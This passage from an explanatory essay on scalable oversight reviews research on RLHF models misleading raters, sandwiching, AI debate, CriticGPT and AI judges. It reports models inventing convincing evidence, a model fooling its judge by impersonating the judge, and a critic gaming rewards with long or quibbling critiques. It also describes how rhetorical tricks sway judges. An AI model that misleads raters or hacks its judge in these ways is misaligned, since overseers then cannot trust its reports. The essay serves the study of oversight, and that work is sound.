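| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story, verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
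| Story, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Approval is not an independent check on a model trained to win it, so a developer who used the same kind of rater to measure progress would have concluded that the model had improved.

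The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the raters wrote. On the stories, the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training. In their full account on ICLR Blogposts, they explain that the code had cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model had not seen the story, so it did not penalize wrong answers, and the model could improve its score only by sounding better.

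Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three settings with a newer model, full stories and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the trial with human raters. They agree that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and add that this has already happened in real products, though the feedback there came from users, not hired raters.

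The figures in the table are therefore useful mainly as evidence of what can happen when the source of the reward cannot tell whether an answer is right, and are poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people. The human raters did have the whole story, but three minutes was too little time to read it.

### Non-experts with an assistant

Researchers in scalable oversight have tried to develop methods that compensate for raters' lack of skill or time. To test these methods, they need tasks that the raters cannot judge but someone else can. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used a design called sandwiching, which Cotra had proposed a year earlier. In this design, the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and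 researchers then judge their success against the experts' answers.

In the experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions, some from specialised exams and some about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. They had five minutes for each story question. They could discuss the questions with a chatbot that was often wrong.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
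| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people alone or the model alone, so they must have been doing more than copying its answers. Some found ways to check its work without redoing it. They asked it for a quotation and then looked for the quotation in the story, or asked about each option in a new conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself.

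The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person in each group who had scored 84% or 89% without help, because people who already outperform the model do not fit the design. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, which nobody can do when the answer is unknown, although accuracy barely improved from the first half of the work to the second.

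Sandwiching assumes that a method that works where experts can mark the answers will also work where nobody can. The results on the exam questions give some reason to doubt this. Even when the group's combined vote was at maximum confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little about the subject to question them.

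Talking with a model does not always help this much. In Bean and colleagues' study of medical questions, people with a chatbot did worse than the chatbot alone, partly because they did not tell it all the symptoms. Bowman's participants, by contrast, had the whole question in front of them.

### Two models argue before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another method, debate, in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Each model has a reason to point out flaws in the other's answer, so the judge does not have to find them. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

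*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters had the story. They could quote from it, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. For comparison, some judges heard a single adviser, whom the researchers assigned the wrong answer half the time.

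| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who can read such stories score about 89%, and debate brought the human judges close to that even though they could read only quotations. When the researchers made the models more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. This is encouraging for debate but worrying for ordinary chatbot use, which is closer to having a single adviser.

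But the experiment was unusually favourable to debate. The judges' main handicap was not seeing the story, and verified quotations gave them the relevant parts. Khan and colleagues expect that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. And a chatbot that is usually right is a better adviser than one that must argue for the wrong answer half the time.

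Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where nothing was hidden from the judge. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues have since run a larger trial, in which 507 people judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. About half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange involving the model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

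Among people who read a debate, the share who chose the right statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who had a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. Debate can therefore help people even when nobody gives the debaters secret evidence. But 57.6% is not much better than guessing, and far below the 88% in the story experiment. Part of the gain came from correcting a misconception that had initially put the debate readers below 50%.

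Combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones brought accuracy to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which fits Goldman's point about independent views.

### When the false side argues well

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found less of an advantage for the truth. Two models accused different suspects in a detective story. Both had the same facts and were told not to invent any. In most debates, the researchers had one side use a rhetorical trick: arguing at greater length, using jargon, slipping in a logical fallacy or repeatedly returning to its first point. That side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

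The tricks moved the verdicts of 369 human judges by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a plausible range of about 3 to 14. Speaking order mattered more, as judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Only 30% of judges could tell which side had used a trick, and those judges were less likely to believe that side.

Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the trick might have a smaller effect in an average debate. They also never let both sides use tricks, and the two sides' tricks might have cancelled out. That would make the contest fair again, but judges would still need some way to recognise the better evidence. Judges who wrote about physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

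A debater can also win with a false argument, without any rhetoric, if the argument is long enough. Suppose a debater presents a proof with 200 steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent may know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the bad step. The judge cannot tell an honest debater who says "there must be a mistake somewhere" from a dishonest one who says the same about a correct proof. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. A proof checker would solve it in mathematics, but most arguments are not in a language a computer can check.

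### Using debate in training

These trials tested whether debate helps a judge reach a verdict. Debate was originally meant for training AI on those verdicts, and a system in training has many chances to learn what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried such training at Google DeepMind with a weaker AI model as the judge instead of a person. The problems were in mathematics and had known answers, which they used only to measure the results.

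Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge by writing comments as if it were the judge. By 60% of the way through training, it did so in almost every answer, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers then had the same model also play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

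The two-point improvement lasted, which matters more than its size. Without known answers, developers cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they cannot stop training in time.

But the critic learned to fool the judge too. In early trials it won almost every time by writing very long critiques, until the researchers limited them to 150 words. They think a model trained by debate will probably exploit its judge unless developers restrict it in a similar way. A word limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly. The critic's instructions made little difference. It was told to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to quibble with them because that earned a higher reward.

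### A model that points out flaws

A critic can also assist a human rater directly. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI built to help people judge ChatGPT's code.

Training a critic raises the original problem again, because a rater who cannot find a bug may be unable to tell a good critique from a bad one. To address this, the researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and record what they had done. The same contractors then ranked critiques of that code, which they were competent to judge because they knew what a good critique had to mention.

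CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs inserted into code than contractors who reviewed the code for a median of about 50 minutes. When the code contained mistakes made by ChatGPT, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in answers from OpenAI's training data that earlier raters had marked as flawless.

The method depends on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a program that would open files only from a folder called "/safedir". The program checked whether the file's location started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that somebody could bypass this check by using a folder with a similar name. A rater who had missed the problem could easily confirm it, because "/safedir-private" also starts with "/safedir".

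Raters cannot check a critique that depends on knowledge they lack, such as how an unfamiliar code library behaves. CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, and a rater who cannot check such a report may reject good code. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that did not exist, so they could evidently check some of its claims.

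### Checking a claim or trusting another model

A critic can help a rater evaluate the work, or the rater may just repeat the critic's verdict. Suppose 50 of 100 programs are wrong, and a critic reports a bug in 40 of the wrong ones and 10 of the correct ones. A rater who always believes the critic gets 80 verdicts right, the same number the critic would get alone. A rater who can test each reported bug rejects the 10 false reports and gets 90 right. Both raters approve the 10 wrong programs in which the critic reported no bug.

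Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found the same distinction among AI judges. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed and criticised answers, and the weaker one judged them. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify.

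In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference. It was no better than the judge, and after receiving its critique, the judge did much less checking and mostly summarised the critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are easy to test before anyone relies on a critic. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique provided most of the benefit and further rounds of argument added almost nothing, so the full debate proposed in 2018 may be unnecessary for tasks like these.

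Many developers now replace human raters with an AI judge, which is cheaper and faster. The people who rely on the result then have to trust the judge. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warned that such a judge may have hidden biases or that a more capable model may exploit it. Later experiments support the warning. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge so that it could hardly solve the problems itself, the critic began inventing quotations and the judge often believed them. Adding a round in which the first model could reply fixed much of this problem. In the trial by Carro and colleagues, debate improved the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.8% to 90.4%, but most of the other judges did not measurably improve.

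*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI models work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify, instead of competing to persuade the judge. For example, if two models disagree about whether a company can repay a loan, the dispute may come down to whether one payment appears in last year's accounts, which a person with no training in finance can look up. But that person still relies on the models to find the point that decides the dispute, and two models that miss the same problem may never disagree about it.

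People can also get a simple check wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore accounts for two kinds of failure: a check may let a false claim through even when the person does it correctly, or the person may do it incorrectly. If the first happens at most 20% of the time and the second at most 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time. It survives three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time, but a person who misunderstands the subject will tend to make the same mistake in all three.
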